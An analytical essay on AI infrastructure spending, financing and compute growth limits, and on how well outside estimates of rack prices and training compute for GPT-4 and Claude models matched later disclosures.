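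The five companies' capital expenditure overtook their operating cash flow when it was expected to. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports capital expenditure of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Capital expenditure had not exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011. The companies cut share buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet raised about $41 billion by borrowing and selling shares.

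Investors have begun to object to AI spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a fall in technology shares to plans by five companies to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Some obligations don't appear in such totals. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven companies have about $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases.

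Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If they are right, the computing capacity bought each year after 2027 will grow only as fast as computation per dollar, by a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 a year. But such forecasts have been far too low before. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

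The case for continued growth rests on revenue and credit. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew roughly fivefold, from about $9 billion to over $47 billion. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's borrowing that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Besides the debt for TPU racks, lenders provided $15.2 billion for five data centers, with Google covering part of the risk that the tenant stops paying rent. Lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028.

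These guarantees make borrowing easier, but they also pass some of the risk to Google and Broadcom, whose finances depend on the same boom. Large technology companies can still borrow more. All five hyperscalers remain profitable, because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over its working life. Even after its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) turned negative, Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

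Labs could also keep increasing their compute for a while after total spending levels off, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world's stock grew more slowly, their share would approach 100% sooner.

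Beyond that point, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. For compute to keep quadrupling each year while computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49, spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Investing about $1 trillion a year in AI would already take almost 1% of world output, so Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI itself greatly sped up the economy.

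A single training run would reach these limits later than the industry as a whole, because it uses a small share of the total. A lab that gives 5% of its compute to final runs could make its largest run several times bigger by reassigning chips it already has, though it can do that only once. If hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion in 2030, as Vanguard forecasts, Epoch AI's conservative $30 billion cluster would take 2.5% of that year's spending and its median $200 billion cluster would take 17%. Its aggressive $1 trillion cluster would take 83%, so it could be built only if total spending rose far above what analysts expect or if its builders spread the purchase over several years.

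## How close have the estimates come to what was later disclosed?

Outsiders have estimated rack prices much more accurately than training compute. HSBC's 2024 forecast for the GB200 rack came within a few percent of what large buyers later paid. A detailed estimate of the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models was probably at least three times too high. Most of that error came from assumptions about how Anthropic used its chips, and almost none from their price.

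### Rack prices

In May 2024, HSBC's analysts forecast that a GB200 NVL72 would sell for about $3 million. Nvidia began selling Blackwell at scale around the end of that year. Patel and Nishball later put the hyperscaler price at $3.1 million, Huang mentioned "about $3 million" in January 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported quotes of $2.8 million to $3.4 million that March. HSBC's forecast was therefore 3% below the hyperscaler price and within 12% of every quote. When Tom's Hardware covered the forecast in 2024, it warned that the hardware might cost "quite a bit more" than the analysts thought, but this proved wrong for the GB200 rack.

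HSBC could start from the price Huang had given two months earlier, $30,000 to $40,000 per Blackwell chip. At the midpoint, 72 chips cost $2.5 million, so HSBC had to estimate only about a sixth of the rack's price. HSBC also forecast $1.8 million for a smaller rack with 36 GPUs, which is $50,000 per GPU, compared with about $42,000 in the full rack. Doubling the smaller rack's price would therefore have given a figure 20% above HSBC's forecast for the full rack.

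The 2026 quotes are the weakest evidence of the GB200's price, because the same source's quotes for the GB300 look too high. The main reason to believe HSBC's estimate was close is that Huang's remark and Patel and Nishball's figure are consistent with it.

A 2025 projection missed by more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected from past growth that a leading system in June 2026 would have 300,000 chips and cost $14 billion, or about $47,000 per chip including its share of the server and network. A GB300 cost about $69,000 on the same basis, nearly 50% more, given Morgan Stanley's figure of $4 million per rack and the usual allowance for the network.

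But the GB300 was also about 50% faster than the projected chip:

- projected: $14 billion / (5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s) = $28 per trillion FLOP/s
- GB300: $69,000 / (2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s) = about $27 per trillion FLOP/s

The projection was almost exactly right about the price of computation, even though it was wrong about the price of a chip. The match is partly luck, since the projected figures are heavily rounded. But Nvidia also charges more for faster chips, so errors in price and speed tend to offset each other in the ratio of the two.

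### What GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost

At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. "It's more than that," Altman replied, according to Wired.

The estimates for the final run alone are lower, at $40 million amortized and $78 million rented. If Altman meant the rental cost of that run, the AI Index's $78 million is at least 22% too low. The cost would exceed $100 million at a rate above $1.75 per A100-hour, which is modestly higher than the $1.37 that the AI Index's figure implies.

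Altman may instead have meant everything OpenAI spent on developing the model. Adding the cost of experiments and staff to the amortized estimate gives $140–190 million, which fits the remark. Even under the narrower meaning, the remark is consistent with Cottier and colleagues' estimate, because its 90% interval extends to four times the central value, or $160 million. Either way, the remark is a weak test because it sets only a minimum, and because Altman made it before either estimate appeared, so the researchers could have taken it into account.

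Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, treated it as a model trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Anthropic then told him that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, although future models would be much bigger (correction reproduced in Willison, 2025).

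The two parts of the correction are consistent. As calculated earlier, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on rented H100s would cost $140 million. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–50 million, that money would have bought 1.4–3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would make Mollick's figure about three to seven times too high. To get 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for $50 million, Anthropic would have had to pay only $0.71 per H100-hour, well below SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.17 per hour for owning the chip.

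Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest why the model looked larger than it was. They include pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists the same loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. But their scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The improvement apparently came from later training, so it was not evidence of a much larger pretraining run.

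OpenAI's models are a clearer example of the same problem. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902 on OpenAI's own scale), but it scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Using the index scores to guess which model had the larger pretraining run would probably have put the two in the wrong order.

### Anthropic's statement on training compute

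On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, made the same point on X. He added that some of the models below that figure had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that many had taken considerably less compute.

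Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The statement covers most models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's strongest, could all have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the limit, and possibly Opus 5.0 as well. Anthropic has not said which models were below it, so the statement doesn't rule out a high estimate for any particular model.

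It is also weak evidence about other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. If that is right, estimates for OpenAI or Google could be accurate even where similar estimates for Anthropic were too high.

Anthropic has an interest in the number. Since June 2026 it has argued that the threshold for regulating large developers should be lowered from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its case is stronger if powerful models fall below the existing threshold. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and says that publishing the information is a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic therefore had business reasons to keep quiet, which makes the statement more credible. Independent evaluators may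 also be able to check such claims, since Anthropic plans to give them access to its internal systems and data.

If the statement is accurate, forecasts of how many models will pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP may be too high as well. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 30 notable models would be above that level by the start of 2027, but one of the most prolific frontier developers has kept most of its 2026 models below it.

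### How Nesov revised the Opus 4 estimate

Nesov estimated that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He based this on the hardware Anthropic probably had at the time, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and on the price Anthropic charges per token. Subtracting an assumed profit margin from that price gives the cost of processing a token, which indicates how large the model is.

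Nesov assumed a mixture-of-experts model, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. He also assumed a fixed number of training tokens for each active parameter:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × (tokens per parameter × active parameters)

After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov changed nearly every input.

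| Assumption | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation used to infer model size | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Resulting training compute | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

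The last row follows from the formula. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. Compute also grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model does more work on each token and trains on more tokens, so reducing the parameters by a factor of 1.44 reduces compute by a factor of 2.1. Together, the two changes lower the estimate by a factor of just over 4.

The hardware assumptions lead to the same reduction. Half as many H100s, each with half the peak speed because of the number format, do a quarter as much computation in the same time. At 40% utilisation, both versions of the training run would take about 12 weeks.

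Nesov had assumed 8-bit training because Nvidia's designs increasingly favored it. On Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, instead of the usual 2 times. But a chip maker's plans are weak evidence of what a lab did on older hardware.

Token prices couldn't reveal the mistake about the model's size. The chip time needed to process a token of a user's input is proportional to the number of active parameters divided by utilisation. A 650-billion-parameter model at 60% utilisation and a 450-billion-parameter model at 40% need chip times within 4% of each other, so both are consistent with the same price and profit margin. Yet their training compute differs by a factor of two, even if both were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

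The revised estimate is still a guess. Nesov adjusted several uncertain inputs to satisfy a single upper limit, and other combinations would satisfy it too. For example, a model with 650 billion active parameters would also have taken just under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if Anthropic had trained it on 39 tokens per parameter. The disclosure shows that the original estimate was probably too high, but not which of the new assumptions are right.

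A much simpler estimate came closer. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* uses a round figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Claude Opus, which is within about 40% of Nesov's revised figure. However, a figure rounded to the nearest power of ten could easily have been further off.

Nesov's original estimate also affected his estimates for other models. His *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) describes a model trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP as "probably Mythos 5". Nesov argues that Mythos 5 probably took no more than four times as much compute as Opus 4. If the Opus 4 estimate falls to a quarter and the ratio stays the same, the Mythos 5 estimate falls to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nesov has similarly cut his forecast for the large run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with 8-bit numbers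 to 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> with 16-bit numbers. Anthropic has disclosed nothing specific about either model, so these reductions depend on the same errors having affected all three estimates.

### Was price or usage the weaker link?

Later evidence also exists for several other estimates, including press reports of Anthropic's spending and Epoch AI's chip counts. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

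| Quantity | Estimate | Later evidence | Estimate divided by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack price | $3.0 million | $3.1 million | 0.97 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2026 | about $9 billion | $8.9 billion | 1.0 |
| Blackwell GPUs sold | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
| Trainium2 chips installed | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 |
| Training compute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.4–3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, from its cost | 3–7 |
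| Training compute, Opus 4 models | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | probably below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | over 3 |

Estimates of usage were clearly less accurate than estimates of price. Estimates of prices and total spending were nearly right, chip counts were less reliable, and estimates of individual training runs were the least reliable. Nesov didn't have to change the price of a chip-hour to bring the Opus estimate below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Price alone could have explained the error only if he had started from a known budget and used a price about a quarter of the true one. The errors in the rack prices were much smaller than that.

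The assumed number format can change an estimate of compute without changing the cost. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, the training run in Nesov's original estimate would have cost about $210 million and the one in the revised estimate about $100 million, so the revision halved the cost but cut the compute to a quarter. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips a lab used, for how long and at what price could still be wrong about the FLOP by a factor of two if they assumed the wrong number format.

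Both estimates of training compute were too high, plausibly because outsiders can more easily see what a lab could do than what it did. Analysts can work out the largest run a company could attempt from satellite images, chip orders and budgets, and find the fastest number format available in the chip specifications. If they assume the lab did the largest run in the fastest format, they will overestimate its compute, and the errors multiply. The GPT-4 estimates are different because they start from a reported chip count and run length. If they are wrong, Altman's remark suggests they are too low.

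The evidence is limited, however. Both tests of training compute concern Anthropic, which chose what to disclose and may be unusually efficient. Overestimates may also be more likely to become known, since a company has more reason to correct a figure that makes its models look expensive than one that makes them look cheap.

The method works much better when a lab reveals even a rough cost for one run, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case shows. With ordinary H100 prices and utilisation, a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars" implies a range of compute in which the highest estimate is about 2.5 times the lowest. When the estimate was based on the lab's total spending, the highest plausible figure for its largest run was 24 times the lowest.
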